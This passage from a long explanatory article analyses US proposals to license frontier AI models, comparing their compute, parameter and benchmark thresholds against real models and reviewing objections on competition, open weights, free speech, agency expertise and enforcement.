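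Mowshowitz did not think there was an easy alternative to letting the agency judge applicants. If every company that met the written requirements had a right to a permit, some would follow the wording while defeating its purpose, so the requirements would have to be much stricter for everybody. Judging the applicant allows lighter rules for careful developers but requires trust in the agency, and he thought the bill relied too much on that trust.

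### Open-weight models

A developer that wanted to publish the weights of a high-concern model would have struggled to get a good deployment score, because it could not trace every user, stop people in particular countries from using the model, prevent dangerous modifications or shut down every copy. Users could also train away the model's safety behaviour.

The bill nevertheless directed officials to weigh the risks and benefits of open-source systems and not to reject them automatically. Mowshowitz considered this contradictory. He argued that no reasonable safety criteria could allow a developer to publish the weights of a model in the high tier.

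Jason Green-Lowe, who had succeeded Larsen as head of the Center, replied to an article by Chilson with *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. He denied that the bill would force all open-source projects to track their users, and noted that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply safety rules fairly. His denial is correct for projects in the low tier, which would have had no duties. It is less reassuring for a high-concern model, because the lack of a plan for tracing its use would still have counted against the application.

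### The fast track

A developer whose system was for a suitable narrow purpose could use a fast-track form of less than two pages and would not pay fees. The bill's examples included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather and economic forecasting, search engines, tools for finding mineral deposits, and image generators that typically produce no more than thirty words of text.

Chilson accused the Center of trying to regulate weather forecasting. Green-Lowe replied that the bill "explicitly exempts" such systems. A small forecasting model would have had no duties, but a large model in the high tier would apparently still have needed to submit the form, because the fast track was a quicker way of applying.

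Mowshowitz wanted eligibility for the fast track to depend on a system's capabilities, since a developer might describe a powerful general model as a search engine. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, pointed out that the problem could arise even with an honest developer, because training for a narrow task could produce broad abilities. For example, an AI system that predicts supply and demand extremely well may need to forecast much of what happens on Earth. The drafters had tried to spare harmless specialised tools, and a fast track does this well for a fraud detector. For large models, combining the list of purposes with a test of general capabilities would have been safer.

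### Judges and appeals

Three randomly chosen officials, called "AI Judges", would decide each application with help from private technical experts. They would normally have 60 days, although the bill allowed for the agency having too few staff to meet this deadline. They could approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for changes. The chatbot company would have to keep its training run stopped until it had an answer.

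A company that lost could go to an appeals board, which could review the whole case again, and then to the ordinary courts. Mowshowitz thought this protected against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give defendants many protections because convicting an innocent person is so bad, but he considered approving a dangerous model worse than refusing a safe one. He suggested easier requirements with fewer chances to appeal. Random panels also made the outcome less predictable, which could hurt companies without making anyone safer.

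Robins viewed the process more favourably. By his account, disagreements tended to lead to refusal, and a second person in the agency had legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough. If so, companies were not the only ones who could contest a decision. He still worried that confidentiality rules could hinder the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, and that the system would depend on officials who believed in its purpose.

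Companies with systems already in existence would have avoided much of this, because the bill contained an exemption for them.

### Chips, liability and emergency powers

The agency would also track high-performance AI chips. In October 2023, the Center for AI Policy had proposed that everyone involved in trading such chips report transfers of ownership, so that the government could keep a registry and see who could train powerful models. Mowshowitz wanted the 2024 bill to specify which chips counted. Robins suggested that developers could train a frontier model on computers spread across many places, which a registry of large chip collections might miss. Mowshowitz expected this method to remain too inefficient for the most dangerous models for some time.

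The liability section would have let people and the government sue AI developers for harm. Developers would have owed a duty of care and faced strict liability, with an exception for genuine errors. Liability would have been joint and several, so a victim could recover the full damages from any one of the responsible parties, such as a large company whose model was used by a criminal with no money. A developer could not have defended itself by arguing that its model was open-source or that the model's misaligned behaviour was unforeseeable.

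In October 2023, the Center asked for strict liability only where a model caused more than $100 million in tangible damage. It argued that AI was changing too quickly for courts to rely on a settled standard of careful practice, and that a developer whose system did so much damage had probably been careless anyway. Mowshowitz supported liability but suspected that the 2024 version went too far.

The heaviest criminal penalties, 10 to 25 years in prison, applied to deliberate offences such as training a system after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly violating a permit's conditions, lying in an application or ignoring an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit was only a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz noticed that this could reward people for not applying.

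In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or halt all frontier AI work. The emergency could last up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but could not think of another way to stop a system that posed an immediate threat. Chilson had complained that the powers could last six months. Green-Lowe answered that they would lapse after two months without presidential approval. He was probably describing a period when the agency could act alone, before the president's longer emergency began.

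### Instructions to the courts

The bill's severability clause caused a separate argument. Most large laws have such a clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. The Center's version stated that even a short interruption could allow "catastrophic harm", and directed courts to amend an unconstitutional part so that it reduced security risks as far as the Constitution allowed.

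Matt Mittelsteadt, a critic of the bill, took this to mean that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. That is an exaggeration, since the clause kept constitutional limits in place. Mowshowitz thought it sensible to let courts preserve Congress's aims, but was not sure it was legal. American judges usually consider writing new statutory language Congress's job, so they might well have ignored the instruction.

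Mowshowitz also asked someone who had done political work outside AI to read the whole bill. This reader called it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one could start work sooner and already had enforcement staff. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB*, who said they had not read the bill, complained that it seemed to treat America as the only country able to build advanced AI. The bill had a scoring factor for preventing use in places with inadequate AI laws, but that would not stop another country from developing its own systems.

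### The 2025 revision

The Center released a new version, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill applied only to the largest general-purpose systems. It exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications.

This threshold was much higher than the one at which the 2024 bill's monthly tests began. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours at 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, which costs about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A developer could spend almost 180 times as much and still be exempt in 2025. The new rule addressed the complaints small developers made in August 2023, but it also let a company avoid the law by building a dangerous model cheaply.

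Under the revised bill, a developer would need independent private auditors to confirm that a frontier system's safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe before deploying it. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. This was still licensing, because a company with a favourable audit could not release its model until the agency agreed. The agency would have less testing to do itself, but the quality of the audits would depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditors.

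The Center's announcement mentioned permits only for deployment. It described minimum standards for data centres on physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks, much like the rules Smith had recommended in September 2023. The group also now spoke of "articulating a standard of care" for developers. It had argued in October 2023 that any sufficiently specific standard could be obsolete within a few years. The proposal kept the emergency powers and added compensation for innocent parties.

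The Center for AI Policy called the new bill ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing, but also "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. It offered to work with congressional offices that wanted only a small part of the text and did not insist on having its name attached.

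## Which AI models would each proposal have covered?

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Center for AI Policy's drafts of 2023 and 2024 would have covered GPT-4, but they differed on weaker models such as Llama 2. Two other Senate bills of 2023 would not have required a licence for any model. The Thune–Klobuchar bill would have regulated particular uses of AI, and the Warren–Graham bill would have licensed very large online platforms.

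The numerical thresholds quickly became outdated. By December 2024, Microsoft had trained a small model with about as much compute as Llama 2, and it scored almost as well as GPT-4 on a standard exam.

### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Thune and Klobuchar sorted AI systems by what people used them for. In AGORA's copy of the bill, a "critical-impact" system is one that makes decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on any of these:

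- the collection of biometric data, such as face scans, without people's consent
- the running of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or of infrastructure in space
- criminal justice

The use must also pose a "significant risk" to safety or constitutional rights. The bill defines this as a combination of severe, intense, highly probable and long-lasting risk of harm. Read strictly, this definition excludes a small chance of catastrophe, which was the main worry of many supporters of licensing.

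A second category, "high-impact", covers systems that developers build specifically to decide who gets housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. DLA Piper expected this group to be substantially larger (*US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework*, 2023). Companies would report to the Secretary of Commerce before deploying these systems and every year afterwards. This duty might not apply to a general-purpose chatbot, even if employers used it to choose staff, because nobody had built it specifically for hiring.

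A company that used GPT-4 to build a tool that advised courts on bail would have to assess the tool's risks at least 30 days before making it public, and certify that it met federal standards once those existed. OpenAI's only duty would be to give the company the information it needed, such as the model's known limitations and an overview of its training data. A court that built the same tool for itself would not have the company's duties, because they applied only to non-government organisations.

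The bill provided for certification and expressly barred the Secretary from blocking a release after reviewing a risk assessment. The Secretary could ban a company from deploying a critical-impact system if the company intentionally broke the law. The Future of Life Institute wanted Congress to add advanced general-purpose AI to the critical-impact category and to let the Secretary keep unacceptably risky systems off the market. Those changes would have brought the bill much closer to licensing.

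The drafters may have considered covering general-purpose models at some point. The section on risk assessments mentions a "critical-impact foundation model", a term that the definitions do not explain. All of this describes the bill as introduced. The Commerce Committee reported an amended version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024).

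### The Warren–Graham bill

Warren and Graham did use licences, but for companies that run "dominant" platforms. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) defines a platform broadly enough to include a chatbot. It lists digital assistants, and it covers services that let users make queries that "access or display a large volume of information". A new commission would designate a platform as dominant if it met all three of these conditions:

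| Condition | Owner is publicly traded | Owner is private |
|---|---|---|
| Importance to other businesses | Can restrict their access to customers or to tools they need | Same |
| Monthly users in the US | 50 million people or 100,000 businesses | 25 million people or 75,000 businesses |
| Overall size | US sales or market value above $550 billion, or 1 billion monthly users worldwide | Assets or yearly earnings above $30 billion, or 1 billion monthly users worldwide |

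OpenAI, the private company that developed GPT-4, probably met the first condition in 2023, because other businesses built products on its models. It did not meet the third, because ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users that November and OpenAI had far less than $30 billion in assets or earnings. It would therefore not have needed a licence.

Under the bill, Meta would have needed a licence for Facebook, which had about 3 billion monthly users, but not for Llama 2, which was a downloadable file rather than an online service. The licence had little to do with the dangers of a model. Lenhart explained that executives would certify each year that the company had complied with the bill's rules on competition, data protection, transparency and national security. The commission could also require dominant platforms to file a notice about AI they made available to the public. Meta might have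 had to file a notice for Llama 2, but this would have been registration rather than licensing, since the commission would not have had to approve the model.

### Five models and their training compute

The table compares the proposals using real models. It estimates each model's training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last column gives scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that the Center for AI Policy used in its first definition.

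| Model | Released | Training compute in FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (0.3 × 10^12) = 3.2 × 10^23 | 44% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 | 69% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25, an outside estimate | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 | 80% |
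| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 | 91% |

The GPT-4 estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. None of the five models reached 10^26 FLOP, the main reporting threshold in Biden's executive order of October 2023.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Only those 37 billion belong in the formula for training compute. Using the total would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times too much. A law with a compute threshold would have to specify which parameter count to use, or a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the model needed a permit.

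### Which models needed permission?

The next table treats each model as a new release under the rules as first written. But Larsen intended to exempt existing open-source models from the August 2023 proposal, and the 2024 bill exempted existing systems.

| Proposal | GPT-3 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, August 2023, original criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
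| The same, without the token criterion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Left open | Left open | Yes | Left open | Very probably |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024: registration and monthly tests, or permits | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024: permits | No | No | Yes, near the frontier | Left to the agency | Probably, near the frontier |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill: certification | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use |
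| Warren–Graham bill: licence for the model | No | No | No | No | No |

The oddest result is in the second row, where GPT-3 would have needed a licence and Llama 2 would not, although Llama 2 scored 25 percentage points higher on the exam. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, well above the August 2023 threshold whether that was 70 or 80 billion. A commenter on the Center for AI Policy's launch post had warned that many academic models with more than 80 billion parameters performed far worse than Llama 2.

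Only the token criterion covered Llama 2, which fell just below several other thresholds. It had 70 billion parameters, its exam score was 1.1 points too low, and Meta would have crossed the later threshold of 10^24 FLOP by training it on 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

Llama 2 fell below the 70% threshold for a licence by too small a margin to be reliable. The same commenter wrote that developers had already adapted Llama 2 into dozens of versions that scored above 70%, and called these "laughably far from threats". He also said that better prompts and corrections for errors in the exam could raise GPT-4's score to 89%, from the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported. Such adjustments could therefore change a score by more than Llama 2 needed to reach the threshold.

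Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained it on 7.5 times as much text. That put its training compute far above 10^24 FLOP, so under the 2024 bill Meta would have had to register its training plan and test the model every month. Meta might also have needed permits, depending on the bill's benchmarks and on how the agency interpreted "at or very near the frontier". Meta released the model nine days after the Center presented the bill to the press.

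The framework's coverage depends on whether Blumenthal and Hawley meant GPT-4 as a minimum level of capability. If they did, Llama 3 70B would probably have been exempt, and DeepSeek-R1 would have been covered because it was more capable than GPT-4. If GPT-4 was just a typical example, a regulator could have included Llama 3 and perhaps Llama 2. Any of the five models would also have needed a licence if it was "used in high-risk situations". DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so an American agency could have restricted its business in the United States but could hardly have stopped it from training the model.

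The $1 billion exemption in the Center's 2025 revision would instead have exempted all five models, because none cost nearly that much to train. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. If the limit applied to a developer's total spending on training, however, OpenAI and Meta might have passed it by 2025.

### How the numbers aged

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, developers would have gained a factor of

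2^(30/9) ≈ 10

in the 30 months from April 2024 to October 2026. A run of 10^23 FLOP would then produce a model about as capable as one that took 10^24 when the Center published its bill. This is an extrapolation from older models, and the real rate may have been higher or lower.

Phi-4, the small Microsoft model of December 2024, suggests that the direction at least was right. It has 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft trained it on about 10 trillion tokens:

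6 × (14 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Phi-4 used about as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, but it scored about 85% on the MMLU exam. It would have been below the Center's thresholds for parameters and compute and above those for tokens and exam score. The comparison probably overstates the progress, because Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a lot of textbook-like material, which suits exams, and Phi-4 was weaker than GPT-4 at recalling facts. Other AI models also wrote much of its training text. The Center's bill would not count the compute used to generate that text, because it measures only the final training run, but the European Union's AI Act does.

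The exam threshold also became outdated quickly. In 2023, the commenter on the Center's launch post expected Llama models to pass 80% within six months. They did so in about eight months, when Meta released Llama 3. By then, a threshold of 70% covered many ordinary models.

Cost thresholds also become outdated, since chips improve too. DeepSeek said that training the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million in chip rental, not counting earlier research and experiments. A licensing rule that applied only above $10 million, the level one commenter had suggested in 2023, would not have covered one of the strongest models of early 2025. Another commenter had objected to a cost threshold for this reason and preferred effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms.

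### Compute after pre-training

Counting only the final pre-training run mattered less in 2023 than it does now, because improvements made after pre-training usually needed far less computation than the run itself. Developers have since made large gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes it more likely to use the approaches that succeed.

DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on the additional training that turned its existing model into DeepSeek-R1, or about 5% of the cost of training the original. The model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 39% to 80%. No plausible compute threshold would have separated the two models, because the additional training used so little compute compared with the first run.

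Some developers use much more compute at this stage. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. A rule that counted only pre-training would have missed about half of the total. California's 2024 bill on frontier models, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold was low enough to cover the largest reinforcement-learning runs but far too high to cover R1.

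R1 also uses more computation per answer than an ordinary chatbot because it writes out long chains of reasoning. None of the thresholds counted computation used after release. A capability test would detect the improvement from this reasoning if testers let the model reason for as long as its users could.

### Would the update clauses have coped?

The Center's 2024 bill gave officials the strongest powers to keep up with technical progress, but they would have had to decide what the 10^24 FLOP threshold was for. If it was meant to mark a fixed level of ability, they would have had to lower it as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the threshold would fall to 4 × 10^23 after one year and 1.6 × 10^23 after two. New models trained with as much compute as Llama 2 would need registration after the first year, and those trained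 with as much as GPT-3 after the second.

To watch only the leading companies, officials would have had to raise the threshold instead. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used for notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. Keeping up with that growth would have meant raising the threshold from 10^24 to at least 1.6 × 10^25 in two years, a hundred times the threshold needed to track a fixed level of ability. The Center had promised both to catch dangerous models and to leave most developers alone, but after a few years no single threshold could have done both.

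According to *RTFB*, the bill's yearly review covered the high-concern thresholds, but the 10^24 FLOP threshold separated the two tiers below high-concern, so the head of the agency would not have had to revisit that figure on a schedule.

The verbal definition of the high-concern tier would have aged better, because "at or very near the frontier" moves as models improve. However, it conflicted with the numerical rule for the lowest tier, which initially deemed any system below 10^24 FLOP to be low-concern. A model like Phi-4 that was unexpectedly good at cyberattacks would have fitted both tiers, because a high-concern system needed only one capability that could pose major security risks. An agency could have treated the higher tier as decisive, but the developer could reasonably have argued that it had no duties.

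Larsen's method of setting the MMLU threshold just above the best open model's score would also have failed because the exam would soon have become too easy. He was willing to raise the threshold when better open models came out. Llama 3 would have pushed it above 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 above 91%. Because some MMLU questions are faulty, that left very little room to raise it further. The agency would have needed a harder exam within 18 months of the original proposal.

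One commenter suggested setting the thresholds each year as a percentage of the best model's performance. Under a 90% rule, for example, GPT-4's score of 86.4% would have put the threshold at about 78%. Llama 3 70B would have passed it, but Llama 2 would not have. The agency would not have to predict progress, but it would lose authority over older models as the best models improved, whether or not the older ones were safe.

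The Warren–Graham bill would have let its commission adjust the thresholds, but not below the figures in the bill, so the commission could not have extended licensing to smaller companies by lowering them. OpenAI might still have grown enough to be covered. It claimed 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, which probably meant about a billion monthly users.

Thune and Klobuchar defined their categories without numerical thresholds, which can become outdated. The Secretary would have had to provide for public comment and updates to the testing standards at least every two years. New standards would normally have taken effect six months to a year after the Secretary issued them. This schedule might have been fast enough for software in a power station, whose use changes little, but Congress would still have had to amend the law to add a new kind of use.

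The framework gave GPT-4 as its only example of a "sophisticated" model and had no clause for updating its coverage. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 after replacing it with better models.

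## What were the objections to licensing, and how were they answered?

Critics mainly argued that licensing would protect large AI companies, cripple open-weight models, violate the constitutional right to free speech, require knowledge that no agency had, and fail once training became cheap or moved abroad. Supporters could answer much of the first objection by setting the licensing threshold high enough to exempt small companies. They had weaker answers on open-weight models and on agencies' lack of knowledge, and the courts have not settled the free speech question.

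### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made a detailed case for regulating frontier models. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

Supporters of licensing argued that rules for particular uses, such as policing, would miss some of the worst dangers. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and users keep discovering abilities after release. For example, users found that models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step. Users also find ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly. Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

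A licence has the advantage of taking effect earlier than a fine, which may come too late if criminals already have a copy of the model. Governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

Even so, the group was tentative about licensing, the strictest of the three ways they described to enforce safety standards. The other two were voluntary certification and an authority that could punish violations. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that the models then in use did not appear to be that dangerous, and that licensing them could be an excessive burden. Two months later, however, Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4 as a model whose developer would need a licence.

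Anderljung and colleagues also explained that a licence for release might not be enough, because an unreleased model can be stolen and the company that built it can do a lot with it. They pointed out that people who hold certain dangerous pathogens in the United States must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. Helen Toner, the interim executive director of CSET, later made a related criticism in a newsletter reposted by the advocacy group Encode. She said many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that extra barriers to release would keep outsiders from examining the models for longer. Her point counts against requiring a licence only for release, the stage that most of the 2023 proposals emphasised.

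### Would licences protect large companies?

Applying for a licence costs money, and large companies can spend more on lawyers, tests and meetings with officials. They can also influence the requirements in ways that keep new competitors out, as Reason (2023) argued.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the resulting concentration would also make AI more dangerous. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applications with the same model, someone it rejects may be rejected everywhere. They also argued that a few companies would decide what chatbots may say and could influence the opinions of millions of users.

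Supporters answered that licensing could exempt smaller models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested an initial exemption for models trained with less than about 10^26 FLOP, an amount they estimated would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. If an application cost $2 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run but triple the cost of a $1 million run, so it makes sense to exempt the smaller developer. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted subsidies for smaller organisations and powers to stop dominant companies from abusing their position. They thought licensing could help small companies that build products on a large model, because somebody would already have checked the model for dangers.

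This answer works well for a start-up that makes a small model or an app, but less well for a company that would have to cross the threshold to catch up with OpenAI or Google. That company could probably afford the application, but a six-month wait might cost it far more than the fees. In *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation*, a blog post sympathetic to AI safety concerns, Beren (2024) wanted regulation to favour new entrants over incumbents. Licensing seems unlikely to do that without large subsidies.

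The threshold also does not address the risk of regulatory capture. An agency would need advice from people who understand the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the companies that need licences. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended seeking advice from academics and civil society, rotating officials between roles, and making officials wait before joining a company they regulated. These measures would reduce the risk, but the companies would still know more than the agency.

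### Would licensing end open-weight models?

The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that open-weight models increase competition among model developers and benefit non-profits such as the institute. Beren credited the open-source community with most of the recent progress in AI safety. A licensing rule meant to make AI safer could therefore slow safety research. A researcher who has a model's weights can examine how it reaches an answer, while one who uses it through a website usually sees only the answer.

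Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open release could be "an important public good", but wanted developers to delay it for the most capable models. They compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the company has fixed it. If tests found no severe risk but left a lot of uncertainty, a developer could keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model for a period such as 12 months, then lift the restrictions if no evidence of severe risk appeared.

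A one-year delay would preserve much of the value of open models for research, but less of their value for competition. The comparison with software flaws is limited. A software company knows when it has finished its fix, but nobody can say when society is ready for a model that helps people make biological weapons, so the delay for such a model could be permanent.

The high threshold also protects open-weight developers less than it seems to. Someone could download a model just below the threshold and train it past that point. Anderljung and colleagues therefore raised the possibility of minimal requirements for publishing models trained with 10 to 100 times less compute. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, those requirements would begin at 10^25 or 10^24. Llama 3 70B, at about 6 × 10^24, might have had to meet them although it was far too small to need a licence.

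*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argued that publishing weights does less for democratisation, innovation and accountability than advocates of open release claim. That may be right, but strict licensing would still conflict with open release. Nobody can take back a published model, so a strict licensing system would have to refuse open release for any model the regulator might want to recall.

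### Is prior approval an unconstitutional restraint on speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, a law that requires permission first is clearly open to challenge as a prior restraint.

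*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of prior restraint. One is a direct ban on publishing, such as the order the government sought in 1971 to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers. To get such an order, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", which it almost never can. In 1979 a court did block a magazine article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

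The other kind is a licensing system, which courts can accept if it has certain safeguards:

1. The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. Applicants can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

Mark and Scher think a licensing law for AI could meet this test. Scher works at MIRI, which wants strict limits on AI development. MIRI's summary page, Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the paper as a starting point because the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise.

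The argument that model weights are speech begins with the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who needed the State Department's permission to publish encryption software in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, so the decision has no legal force, but other courts have followed its reasoning.

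Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that weights are very different from source code because they are billions of numbers that tell a computer what to do, and even an expert cannot read them. He argued that people's ability to learn something from weights is not enough to make them speech. He quoted the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who said that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a training process produces the weights, so no human writes them.

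A ruling in February 2026 gave this view some support. New Jersey had banned distributing computer files for 3D-printing guns to people without a manufacturer's licence or registration. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code" with no expressive use. Defense Distributed lost because it had not given the court enough facts to tell whether its files were purely functional. An AI developer could still try to show that its weights are expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that appeals courts disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

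The argument that a model's output is speech is stronger for chatbots, because they produce language. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on the right to receive information, which does not require a human speaker. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, for example. Paradis (2024) cited that year's Supreme Court decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which treated social media companies' choices about what to show users as protected editorial judgment.

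On the other side, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argued in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that not all model output is protected, because a model does not intend to say anything. Salib thought the output was not protected speech, but that the First Amendment would still give models weaker protection as tools that help people speak or listen, like loudspeakers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech at that stage of a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used the chatbot.

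The question about output matters even if weights are not speech. Rozenshtein conceded that the government might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. He thought restrictions on weights usually avoided this problem because most people use models over the internet. Refusing a licence would stop that use too, so his argument supports limits on open weights better than it supports full licensing.

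If a court found that licensing restricted speech, it would next ask whether the law depended on content. Courts uphold a content-neutral law if it is substantially related to an important government interest. A law that targets particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to show. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer looks neutral, but testing whether it will explain how to make a pathogen depends on what the model writes.

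Mark and Scher thought that even the pathogen test might survive a court challenge. In 2010, the Supreme Court let the government ban people from training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher expected courts to find biological weapons a more convincing reason for licensing than the possibility of losing control of AI.

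The biggest remaining difficulty is the requirement that the government justify refusing a license. Tegmark and Bengio wanted developers to have to prove that their models were safe. If courts treated the models as speech, Congress might have to give up that burden on developers, which was the proposal's main attraction for many supporters. The requirement for clear standards would also be a problem, because the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had none and the Center for AI Policy's bill let officials consider an applicant's reputation.

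Events in 2026 showed why such safeguards matter. In June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called this licensing without public rules and warned that officials could secretly demand changes to what models say. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the concern is reasonable. A licensing law with published standards and a right of appeal might protect speech better than informal pressure.

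### Could an agency judge the applications?

AI regulators in 2023 had no evidence comparable to the clinical trial results that officials can usually cite when they refuse a drug. Guha and colleagues warned that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" have no obvious meaning, and that turning some principles into tests may be technically impossible. They also thought a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of agencies that already had authority over AI. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in AI governance, warned that gaps in tools and talent could make regulation counterproductive.

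Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, identified several ways in which drug approval is a poor model for frontier AI. The product is hard to define because a developer may change a model every few weeks. Regulators also cannot reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms. A trial with 10,000 patients can show how often a drug causes a heart attack, but no similar trial can show how often a model will cause a catastrophe. The risks of AI may also spread from one place to another, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it.

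An agency could get some of the expertise it needed by paying high salaries and hiring outside experts, as the Center for AI Policy proposed. But it could not hire people who knew how to prove a model safe, because nobody did. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that no robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed. They wanted governments to invest in standards and testing first, and warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules.

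Their own example of a risk scale shows how difficult the decisions would be. A general assistant that could read and summarise biology papers at a human level, but produce no new insights, would fall into the uncertain category. One that could help design vaccines, and also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards. An official would have to tell these apart before the public had used either. The official would also need to know how much the model added to what people could already do, which might require an experiment comparing people with and without access.

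Guha and colleagues preferred to start with reports of harmful incidents and outside audits supervised by the government. With these, the government could learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically increasing its staff. But the incident reports, like CSET's incident records, would do little to prevent a first catastrophe.

Supporters can also reply that if an agency cannot tell whether a model is safe, its developer probably cannot either. That is true, but it leaves open what the agency should do when nobody knows. Refusing by default would block many harmless models, and approving by default would make the licence close to a registration. An agency in 2023 could not have certified that a model was safe, but it could have based a licence on whether the company protected its weights from theft, tested for known dangers and had a plan for emergencies.

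### Could the government enforce a licence?

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that criminals would train models without a licence. The government could watch data centres for large training runs, but it would have to watch more of them as training became cheaper. For example, they said, the cost of training an image recognition system to a given level fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, had cost less than $1 million to train.

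The Falcon estimate is probably a little optimistic. The developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or

384 × 60 × 24 ≈ 553,000 chip-hours.

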